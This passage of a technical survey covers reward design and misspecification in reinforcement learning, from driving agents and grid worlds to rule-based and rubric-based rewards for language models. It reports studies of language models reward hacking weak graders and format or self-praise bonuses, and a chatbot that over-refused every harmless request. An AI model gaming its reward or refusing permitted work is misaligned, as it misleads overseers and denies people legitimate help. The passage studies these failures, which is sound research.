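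Sometimes it is unclear whether the agent has done worse. In the diabetes task, larger networks gave the patient more insulin and reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues count this as a fall in the true return because they define the true reward as the cost to a patient with little money. They put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so extra insulin saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 units to prevent one visit. A patient who cared only about health would prefer the larger networks. The COVID agent is similarly hard to judge. It imposed restrictions early, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, and it counts as misaligned only because the true reward includes a political penalty for acting before the public can see the danger.

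Risk penalties can also make an agent too cautious, as with the car that froze at the junction. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) aims to reduce this by adding learned information about safety to the agent's input, so that the agent can explore without avoiding every risky state. In the paper's tests, this improved task performance and reduced violations during training.

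## Errors reward designers make and checks that find them

A designer can find many faults in a reward function before training an agent by calculating the return for a few imagined episodes. Knox and colleagues did this for autonomous driving. They reviewed 19 papers, mostly from leading robotics and machine learning venues, and examined ten closely, writing to the researchers for details missing from the papers. They also proposed eight checks that a designer can apply to any reward function, regardless of the learning algorithm.

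### Crashing or staying parked

The simplest check compares the returns of two episodes. In one, a car drives well but crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Everyone would prefer the parked car, so it should have the higher return. Knox and colleagues could calculate both returns for nine of the ten papers, and the crash had the higher return in seven of them.

One of the seven is the reward published in 2017 with the CARLA simulator. It adds 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h increase in speed. It subtracts 2 if the car moves fully into the opposite lane and 0.00002 if the car is completely wrecked. On a 1-kilometre route, a car that reaches 60 km/h, moves fully into the opposite lane and is wrecked halfway has a return of about 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002 ≈ 501. The parked car has a return of 0. The damage penalty would have to be about 25 million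 times larger for the wrecked car to score below the parked one.

In another of the seven, a collision subtracts 10 from the reward, and each tenth of a second at the ideal speed adds almost 5. The penalty therefore cancels only about 0.2 seconds of driving at that speed, and a car that crashes halfway along a 125-metre route still has a return of about 600.

### How much risk a reward allows

A reward can correctly rank staying parked above crashing and still encourage dangerous driving. In an example from Knox's slides, a successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked has a return of 0, and a crash has a return of −50. A car that crashes on one drive in ten and completes the other nine has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked.

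The indifference point measures how much risk a reward allows. It is the success probability p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose a successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked −5 and a crash −10. Then −5 = 10p − 10(1 − p), so p = 0.25. Driving has the higher expected return whenever more than a quarter of drives succeed, even if the car crashes on nearly all the others. To compare this with road statistics, Knox and colleagues convert it to a distance:

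km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

Here p/(1 − p) is the number of successful drives per crash, and 0.5 is the fraction of the route that the car covers on a drive that ends in a crash. With p = 0.25 and a 1-kilometre route, the result is 0.83 kilometres per crash.

The table applies the formula to the two rewards that ranked the parked car above the crash. One comes from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. The other, by Isele and colleagues, is the basis for the junction example.

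| | LeTS-Drive | Isele and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Return for a successful drive | −31.4 | 0.8 |
| Return for staying parked | −120 | −1 |
| Return for crashing halfway | −2,342 | −10.1 |
| Indifference point p | 0.962 | 0.835 |
| Route length | 40 m | 20 m |
| Kilometres per crash | 1.02 | 0.11 |

(Knox and colleagues print −516 for the LeTS-Drive crash, which leaves out the car's speed, but their value of p matches −2,342.)

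For comparison, they estimated how far drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 travel per crash. Under the strictest of the nine rewards, LeTS-Drive's, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as those teenagers would still earn more reward by driving than by staying parked. The estimate is rough because it uses police-reported collisions and a multiplier for alcohol, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large. One of the nine papers is about a racing video game, so road safety is not a fair standard for it.

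The junction reward has the same weakness. Its returns are 10 for crossing safely at once, −5 for never crossing and −100 for a crash, so p is 95/110, or 0.86. Crossing has a higher expected return than standing still as long as fewer than about 14% of crossings end in a crash. To lower that threshold to one in 1,000, the designer would have to raise the crash penalty from 100 to 14,990.

One objection is that such a large penalty will make an unskilled car freeze, as it did at the junction. Knox and colleagues reply that a good starting policy or carefully designed shaping can get the car past this stage. They argue that the true reward should not change as the car improves, because it defines the task. They would therefore have the designer set the true crash penalty at a level people would accept and soften it early in training only through temporary shaping.

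They did not test this and list a demonstration as future work. At the junction, the full penalty would still stop the car, because even a wide gap has a crash probability of 0.02. But that is the right outcome if people will accept at most one crash in 1,000.

Training software can also undo a well-chosen penalty. Knox's slides give the example of a reward function that assigns −1,000,000 to a collision and +1 to arriving. If the software clips rewards to between −1 and 1, a collision subtracts only as much as an arrival adds. If staying parked earns 0, driving then has a higher expected reward than staying parked once the chance of arriving exceeds 0.5, whereas without clipping that chance would have to be almost 1.

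### The eight checks

A reward is faulty if it fails any of the first five checks in the table, and may be faulty if it fails any of the last three.

| Check | Sign of a problem | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward covers how to drive as well as outcomes, with no guarantee that this is harmless | At least 13 of 19 used shaping |
| 2. Preference order | A worse episode has a higher return | 7 of 9 |
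| 3. Risk tolerance | The indifference point allows more risk than people would | 9 of 9 |
| 4. Loopholes | Trained agents repeatedly do something undesirable that raises their return | One mild case |
| 5. Missing outcomes | The reward ignores something people care about | 10 of 10 |
| 6. Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome | Not counted |
| 7. Trial and error | The designer adjusts the reward until the agent performs well | 8 of 8 whose designers described their process |
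| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward, the discount factor, the time step or the rules for ending an episode | 9 of 10 |

The shaping terms included a bonus for overtaking, a penalty for steering away from straight ahead and a penalty for having the indicator on. Knox and colleagues examined ten papers closely, including eight of the 13 with shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed policy invariance. Only one described a harmful effect. Its racing cars kept to the middle of the track instead of taking the best line.

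To test for a loophole, the designer takes an episode with the undesirable behaviour and changes it just enough to remove that behaviour. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the behaviour. Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because the researchers had already noticed such loopholes and adjusted the reward.

Designers can check a driving reward for missing outcomes by comparing it with a list that includes progress, travel time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, passenger experience and effects on people outside the car. This takes some judgement, since a penalty for acceleration might partly cover both fuel and comfort. A reward can also include an outcome but measure it badly. If the reward for progress is the fraction of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same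 on average as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, although most passengers would prefer the second.

Redundant terms make weights hard to interpret. A penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both count damage to the car, so the designer should remove that damage from one of them. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that designers don't have to choose weights by intuition. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so reducing the risk of a death by one in a million would be worth $11.60. Outcomes such as a frightening ride are harder to price.

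Tuning a reward by trial and error is a warning sign because the designer is adjusting the problem to suit a particular solution. The reward may work only with the algorithm, training time and roads used for tuning, which would make comparisons with other algorithms unfair. Knox and colleagues consider trial and error acceptable for a separate shaping reward. They also accept changes to the true reward when the designer learns something new about what the task requires from an agent's behaviour.

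### What trial and error does to a reward

For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then measured the consequences of this practice in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. Eating satisfies hunger for only one step, and the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step and then has to go back to the water.

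A reward function for this task assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues chose each number from nine values between −1 and 1 and discarded the functions that plainly favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196. They trained Q-learning agents on every remaining function with several discount factors and learning rates, and ranked the functions by how well the agents did on the task metric.

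The rankings barely agreed. The rank correlation between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 was 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the two rankings put only slightly more than half of all pairs of rewards in the same order. The other comparisons gave correlations from 0.04 to 0.12. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it avoided hunger on about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps with a discount factor of 0.8, but on only about 13,000 with 0.99.

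Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. With a smaller set of 107 rewards and four algorithms, correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the unshaped task metric. Random variation between training runs also lowers such correlations, so part of the disagreement may be noise. But Booth and colleagues retrained agents on some of the most extreme cases up to 1,000 times, and the differences remained.

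They then asked 30 people to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task in a one-hour session. They called the participants experts but required only research experience with reinforcement learning or a course that covered it in depth. The group had one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates.

All but one of the designers shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the submitted rewards had a best policy that did as well on the task metric as the true best policy. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did, so the other 53% failed to encode the task in at least one layout.

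Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. They retrained agents on all of each participant's rewards, using standard versions of three algorithms. For 15 of the 22, an earlier reward did much better than the submitted one with at least one algorithm. In one case, the earlier reward scored 138,092 and the submitted one 1,031. This is a loose test of overfitting, because a participant who picked a reward at random would often fail it too. But the results show that the submitted rewards did not work reliably with other algorithms.

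### Scoring states instead of adding up rewards

Booth and colleagues attribute the invalid rewards mainly to participants scoring how good each state was. In all, 83% reasoned roughly that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best and so gets 1, being both is worst and so gets the lowest number, and the other two states fall in between. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over an episode.

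One participant submitted a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for having just one of these needs and −0.05 for having both. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns about 0.5 per step. Compare this with a round trip to the food, assuming that the agent does not become thirsty on the way and then eats for ten steps, the average time before thirst returns:

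| Distance to the food | Walking there | Eating | Walking back | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 1.5 | 10 | −0.15 | 0.71 |
| 9 steps | 4.5 | 10 | −0.45 | 0.50 |

With the food three steps away, the trip is clearly worthwhile. At nine steps, it only matches staying at the water before accounting for thirst. The agent has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty on the way, which makes the trip worse than staying, so the best policy is to drink forever and never eat. The submitted reward included a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, even though the same participant had said during the session that this was a bad idea because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food.

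These participants confused reward with value. Not being thirsty is useful because it lets the agent eat, and the value function already accounts for that, so a reward of 0.5 for every step without thirst counts the benefit again. The waiting bonus at the junction had the same fault.

The study covers one small grid world with a known task metric, and the participants had only an hour to design their rewards. Real tasks often have no agreed metric, which makes errors harder to avoid and to measure. But this task was simple enough that the participants could have checked their rewards with a few lines of arithmetic. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm.

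### Rewards written by language models

Designers now also ask language models to write reward functions. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, mainly on grid worlds where an agent must, for example, find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a Python reward function for each task from a description of the task, and PPO agents trained on it.

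Two faults were common in the reward functions. One was a small reward repeated so often that its total outweighed the reward for finishing. In the door-and-key task, one function added 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. The other was misunderstanding the environment's code, such as using the wrong number for an action. These errors disappeared when the prompt described the interface in full, which suggests that they came largely from an incomplete description.

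To repair a faulty reward, the researchers trained an agent on it for 500 episodes and sent the results to the language model. If the average shaped return was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20%, they warned the model that the agent might be collecting shaping rewards without completing the task. The model could revise its reward function up to three times. The table gives average success rates over ten runs.

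| Task | No shaping | First attempt | After revision | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Revision helped greatly in the first two tasks, but in the last two the agent did best without shaping. The warnings also account for less of the improvement than the table suggests, because the revision prompts included a general list of common faults that the first prompt lacked. In KeyCorridor, success was 11.5% with only the numerical results and 70.7% with the list but no specific warnings.

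In a fairer comparison, Wang, Tang and colleagues also put the list of known mistakes and a full description of the interface in the first prompt. Across three language models and two tasks, revision then changed the success rate by between −5.6 and +15.7 percentage points, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a simple search without fault diagnosis worked about as well. In this search, the model wrote two candidate functions, the program chose one by trial results, the model wrote two revisions guided by the numerical results, and the program trained the final agent on the best function. Designers can therefore get much of the benefit by fully describing the environment and listing known mistakes at the start.

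The automatic warning also produced false alarms. In a small test with three runs, removing the warning raised success in KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. The problem was worse for simulated walking and running robots, which have no single moment of success. The program recorded their success rate as zero, so every trial set off the warning. The language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. A one-legged hopping robot reached a return of 882 when trained on the original reward and 525 with the revised rewards, over the same total number of episodes.

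### Treating the written reward as evidence

If designers make mistakes this often, an agent might do better not to take its reward literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. They assume that the designer tested the reward in a particular training environment and that it produced good behaviour there. For each possible true reward, they estimate how likely the designer was to write this one:

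P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, and β measures the designer's skill. Bayes' theorem then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

In the main example, a robot crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. The designer never thinks about lava, and the training environment has none. For simplicity, suppose she could have written only two rewards, one that makes the robot avoid grass and one that leads it across four cells of grass. She writes the first. The table covers three possible true rewards, equally likely at the start, with β = 1.

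| Possible true reward per cell | Value of avoiding grass | Value of crossing grass | Chance she writes the first reward | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass −1, lava 0 | 0 | −4 | 0.982 | 49.5% |
| Grass −1, lava −10 | 0 | −4 | 0.982 | 49.5% |
| Grass +1, lava 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.9% |

The written reward is strong evidence that the designer dislikes grass but no evidence about lava, because any penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour in training. When the robot later encounters lava, it goes straight across if it takes the reward literally, but takes a detour if it plans for the worst plausible reward.

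The same reasoning helps when measurements conflict. In another example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, two sensors always identify the target together in training, but later one classifies some cells as the target while the other classifies them as grass. The robot heads for a cell that both classify as the target. The researchers report that their approach did much better in such grid worlds than taking the reward literally.

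The exact calculation takes a lot of computation because the program must predict the robot's behaviour under every reward the designer might have written. The program can approximate it by sampling some of these rewards, or by treating the robot's behaviour in training as if it were expert demonstrations. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to several environments. The designer writes a separate reward for each one, and the program looks for a true reward that explains them all.

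Inverse reward design has a weak point, which is its assumption that the written reward works in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes the same assumption, that the designer approximately solves the design problem. In the Hungry Thirsty study, 17% of the rewards failed even in the easier layouts, and an agent that relied on such a reward would draw the wrong conclusion. But the study also supports the basic idea, since many rewards worked in easy layouts and failed in hard ones. A cautious robot may also avoid harmless things only because they were absent from training.

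### Correcting a reward from preferences

People can often recognise the better of two episodes even when they cannot write a good reward. One option is to learn the whole reward from such comparisons, but this usually takes many of them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps the designer's reward and learns only a correction:

corrected reward = written reward + g(s, a, s′)

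The correction g is a neural network that starts at zero. In each round, an agent trains on the current reward, and a person compares its episodes with those of a reference policy, such as a simple hand-written controller. The reference policy does not have to be very good, because it serves as a contrast to behaviour that exploits the reward. The program then adjusts g to match the person's choices.

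The method assumes that the chance of preferring episode A to episode B is σ(G(A) − G(B)), where σ is the earlier function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the junction with the 0.2 waiting bonus, suppose both episodes end in a safe crossing, but A waits one step first and B waits 45. Their shaped returns are 10.1 and 14.5, so the formula gives a 1% chance that a person prefers A. If the person does prefer A, the reward needs correcting.

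The program could raise the return of A or lower that of B, and two extra terms in the training objective guide this choice. The first keeps g small on both episodes when the written reward already ranks them correctly. The second keeps g small on the preferred episode when the ranking is wrong, so the correction falls mainly on the rejected one. This suits written rewards that are too high for some behaviour, which is the most common cause of reward hacking according to the paper. Both terms weaken over successive rounds in case this assumption is wrong.

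Here, a correction of −0.2 for each waiting step cancels the bonus. It lowers A's return by 0.2 to 9.9 and B's by 9 to 5.5. The predicted chance of preferring A rises to 99%.

On Pan and colleagues' benchmark tasks, the method matched or outperformed the alternatives and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But the preferences were simulated from the known true reward, so the experiments do not show how well the method handles people who are inconsistent or miss a subtle fault. Comparing single episodes is also an indirect way to learn how much risk people will accept. Almost everyone prefers a parked car to a crash, and that preference fits a crash penalty of 1,000 as well as one of 100,000. Knox and colleagues recommend applying their checks, including the one for indifference points, to learned rewards too.

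### A checking procedure

The following procedure combines these checks with separate records of the true and shaped returns.

1. Write the true reward without any hints, preferably so that its total has a plain meaning. With 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, for example, the expected return is the probability of winning.
2. Before training, calculate the return by hand for a success, a failure halfway, doing nothing and any loop the agent could repeat. Check the order, then calculate the indifference point and compare it with the risk people would accept.
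3. Put all shaping terms in a separate function. Record the discount factor, the length of a time step, the rules for ending an episode and any clipping.
4. At regular intervals, run the current policy without further learning. For each test episode, log the true return, the total from each shaping term and the task metric.
5. Plot the true and shaped returns side by side. If the shaped return rises while the true return falls, look at the episodes with the largest difference between the two and apply the loophole test.
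6. Repeat the training with another algorithm, another discount factor and layouts that played no part in the design.
7. If the results are poor, adjust only the shaping. Change the true reward only when the definition of success has changed, and write down why.

The shaping totals from step 4 can reveal a fault even when the agent seems to be doing well. The table gives these undiscounted totals for three policies at the junction. The last two columns use a potential of 20 for standing at the line, first with correct code and then with the earlier mistake of not removing the potential when time runs out.

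| Policy | True return | Waiting bonus of 0.2 | Correct potential | Potential with the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross at the first wide gap | 7.7 | 0.2 | −20 | −20 |
| Wait until six steps remain | 3.2 | 9.0 | −20 | −19.7 |
| Never cross | −5.0 | 10.0 | −20 | 0 |

A correct potential adds the same total to every episode that starts from the same state, so if the logged total varies with the episode's length or outcome, the code contains an error. With discounting, the designer should discount the logged shaping rewards in the same way before comparing totals. An ordinary bonus has no fixed total, so the designer has to compare policies instead. Here the bonus adds most to the policy with the lowest true return, which a few hand-written test policies would reveal before training.

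## Rule-based rewards in training language models

Companies that train language models, the networks behind chatbots, add hand-written rules to the reward much as designers of driving agents do. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the terms of reinforcement learning apply to language models. The policy is the language model. The state is the user's prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and an episode is one complete answer. The reward is usually zero until the answer ends, and the discount factor is usually 1.

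If a program can check the answer, as with a sum, the program can supply the reward. Otherwise the reward often comes from a reward model (a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers) or from a second language model that grades the answers.

Because the score is given only at the end of an answer, a rule term can rarely guide training without changing the objective. A potential-based term would leave the objective unchanged because it adds the same total to every answer to a given prompt, whereas a rule term that scores finished answers adds more to some than to others.

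### Scoring refusals against a list of rules

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt at OpenAI to train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests politely without also refusing harmless ones. The researchers began with a policy that assigns a type of response to each kind of request. A request for criminal advice calls for a short apology and a plain refusal, while a message about self-harm calls for a more sympathetic refusal. The chatbot should help with a request to classify a hateful sentence, because the user isn't asking for new hateful text.

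The method turns this policy into a reward as follows:

1. The researchers split the rules into propositions, which are statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language".
2. They sort combinations of propositions into five classes, from ideal to disallowed. For a criminal request, a brief apology with a refusal is ideal, a refusal that lectures the user is worse, and instructions for the crime are worst.
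3. A grader model reads the prompt, the answer and a proposition, and replies yes or no. The program uses the probabilities of the two replies to estimate how likely the proposition is to be true.
4. The program combines these estimates into a probability for each class.
5. It multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds the sum to the score from an ordinary reward model.

The total reward for an answer is therefore

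R_total = R_model + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where each φ is a probability from the grader. There are between 18 and 23 of them, depending on the type of response. Like a risk estimate, each is only as good as the model that produces it. The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to refine the grader's instructions. On these, their largest grader judged 93.6% of propositions correctly and their smallest only 43.8%.

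Mu and colleagues did not choose the weights by trial and error. They generated four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts, typically one ideal, two flawed and one unacceptable, so the rules determined the correct order. They then fitted the weights to minimise the average of

loss = max(0, 1 + R_total(worse answer) − R_total(better answer))

The loss is zero when the better answer's total reward is at least 1 higher than the worse answer's. Suppose a reward model trained only for helpfulness gives a polite refusal 0.5 and a set of harmful instructions 2.0. Let the only feature, with weight w, be the probability that the answer complies with the request, which the grader puts at 0.1 for the refusal and 0.9 for the instructions. The loss is then max(0, 2.5 + 0.8w), which reaches zero at w = −3.125. The total rewards become 0.19 for the refusal and −0.81 for the instructions. A reward model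 that favored helpfulness more strongly would need a larger penalty, so the fitted weights suit only the reward model they were fitted to.

The table compares three chatbots. The first learned only from data on helpfulness, the second also from safety ratings by human annotators, and the third from the rules. Researchers on the team judged the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

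| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules get the better combined score, but that score weights harmful answers and needless refusals about equally. A designer who considers harmful answers much worse would choose the second chatbot. The difference is similar on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, where the second chatbot avoided disallowed content 99.8% of the time and the third 96.0%.

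The human ratings caused a failure similar to that of the car that froze at the junction. In the first attempt, the chatbot refused every harmless request in the test set and so scored perfectly on safety. Only a third of the rated sets for harmless requests included a refusal with a low rating, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The researchers had to add bad refusals to the data by hand to make the human ratings a fair comparison. The rule-based reward penalises each needless refusal directly.

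Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand, at equal intervals from 1 for an ideal answer to −1 for a disallowed one. With these weights multiplied by ten, a medium-sized model gave safe answers 98.6% of the time, up from 94.5% with fitted weights, but it answered only 87.7% of harmless requests, down from 93.7%. (Judging by its text, the paper appears to have swapped the headings of these two columns in its table of raw results.) The weights still determine how much the model trades helpfulness for safety. Fitting them to a ranking sets the order of the answers but not how far apart their scores should be.

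### A separate rubric for every question

Mu and colleagues used one list of rules for all requests of a given type, which works when the desired behaviour can be divided into simple checks. They expected more difficulty with tasks such as writing a good essay. Since 2025, researchers have extended the approach to open-ended questions by writing a separate list of criteria, or rubric, for each prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) is an early example. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) uses criteria for both facts and reasoning steps, lets the model revise its best attempts based on the criteria they failed, and reports better results than earlier reinforcement learning methods on 14 benchmarks. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) also cover newer methods that revise the rubric during training.

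A rubric gives each criterion a weight, positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The reward is the total weight of the criteria the answer gets right divided by the total weight of all criteria, ignoring signs. For example, a medical rubric might give 5 for the correct diagnosis, 3 for advice on when to see a doctor, 2 for listing side effects and −2 for recommending an unsafe dose. An answer that leaves out only the side effects scores (5 + 3 + 2)/12 = 0.83, where the last 2 is for avoiding the unsafe dose.

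In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how well a rubric-based reward holds up under training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. In some runs, GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak grader, applied the rubrics, and in others the stronger GPT-OSS-120B did. A panel of three stronger models from different companies graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades played no part in training.

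Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits the panel rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
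| New credits the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the training reward rose steeply while the panel's score levelled off. The 83% agreement on ordinary answers was a poor guide to this, because training favours the answers that the grader overrates. Similarly, an agent penalised for estimated risk favours the actions whose risk the risk model underestimates. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader kept improving to the end. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, larger networks often had lower true returns, but here models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak grader about as much as the smaller one.

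The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the answer satisfied only some of them. In 35%, the grader treated something as stated when the answer only implied it or left it out. In the other 29%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required point. The strong grader made about one-seventh as many mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions.

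A panel of leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign that doesn't require one. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. With the weak grader, it peaked in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, although the training reward was still rising at the end.

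### What the rubrics left out

A correct grader would have solved only part of the problem. The panel preferred the medical model trained with the strong grader to the original on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

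The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% was for avoiding faults or for claims that the grader had to check for truth. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way it could mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, which adds about 13 points to a reward out of 100. Failing every criterion in the 8.6% group would have lowered the reward by only about 4 points.

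Like the driving checks, the rubric omits some outcomes, so the grader can't correct this fault. The evidence for the cause is only correlational because the researchers did not retrain the model with more weight on faults. They also trained each version only once and used language models to judge overall quality. But longer answers did contain more false claims, which a reader would notice even if a rubric didn't cover them.

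### Terms for length and format

A designer might discourage long answers by penalising each token. As with the penalty for waiting at the junction, the designer must decide how much delay a better result is worth. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each token subtracts 0.0001. If 2,000 extra tokens of reasoning raise the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 75%, they add 0.15 to the expected reward but subtract 0.20 in penalties, so training favours the shorter and less accurate answer.

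A small penalty can also have a large effect because of how many language models train. A common method, GRPO, generates a group of answers to the same prompt and rescales their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The algorithm then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If every answer in a group gets full marks from the rubric, only the length penalty separates them, even if the designer meant it to be minor. If four answers have 500 tokens and four have 1,500, the shorter ones get an advantage of +1 and the longer ones −1, whether the penalty per token is 0.0001 or 0.00001. This is common late in training. At one late checkpoint in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers got full rubric credit in 41.2% of groups.

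Format terms check whether an answer has a required layout. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the harm a layout bonus can do when layout is unrelated to quality. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on a grader's score plus 0.5 whenever the answer had a chosen feature, which was either a particular layout, particular words, a phrase of blessing, or praise for the answer itself. Because they had added the bonus themselves, they could track it separately from the grader's score.

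They dated the start of reward hacking to the step where the gap between the two rewards and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had both become large. In the runs on an instruction-following task, this happened at the following steps:

| Bonus for | Hacking began at step | Score on an instruction-following test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | – | 33.3 |
| Particular words | 116 | 27.3 |
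| A particular layout | 301 | 27.3 |
| Praise for the answer itself | 478 | 23.7 |

The untrained model scored 31.7, so training with any of the bonuses left the model worse than no training. The model exploited the layout bonus more gradually than the others. When the researchers asked the untrained model to produce the layout, it succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A bonus that the model cannot yet earn reliably may therefore seem harmless at first. Two of the eight runs showed no hacking, including the one with a layout bonus on medical questions. The researchers suspect that the model produced those features too rarely for the bonus to reinforce them, and that longer training might have led to hacking.

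The model found a bonus sooner if the rewarded feature tended to appear in answers that were good anyway. An early check is less reliable in such cases because the bonus and the real score still agree.

### Rewarding partial progress

Some language models work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer by running commands and reading the results. Their rewards are sparse, and GRPO makes this problem worse. If all the attempts in a group fail, they get the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. With a success rate of 5% and eight attempts per group, this happens in 0.95⁸, or 66%, of groups.

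Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, add a reward for progress. They built 1,170 practice tasks backwards from known solutions. For example, a program generates a shop's complete and correct sales records, then corrupts the files and records how, and the agent has to repair them. Because the correct state after every stage is known, the program can score the agent's files after each turn.

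The score Φ is a number from 0 to 1. Each stage has a weight, and its credit cannot exceed that of the weakest stage it depends on, so a correct total calculated from a wrong table earns nothing. The agent gains reward when Φ rises and loses it when Φ falls. Over a whole attempt, these changes add up to the final value, and the total is

R = (1 if the attempt passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × Φ(final state)

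This resembles potential-based shaping, but Hu and colleagues do not return the potential to zero at the end, which is the step that makes such shaping policy invariant. If they did, every failed attempt would again have the same total reward, and the group would again give no signal. They state that omitting this step changes the objective.

They instead keep a weaker condition, that no failed attempt can score higher than a successful one. A successful attempt always has Φ = 1 and earns 1.25, while a failed one earns at most 0.25, so an agent never gains by giving up a certain success for partial progress. An agent that repairs every file but runs out of time before submitting the work earns 0.25.

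The condition does not guarantee that a policy that succeeds more often has a higher expected reward. Suppose policy A passes 10% of the time and its failures reach an average progress of 0.9, while policy B passes 20% of the time and its failures reach an average of only 0.1.

| Policy | From successes | From failures | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 × 1.25 = 0.125 | 0.90 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.203 | 0.328 |
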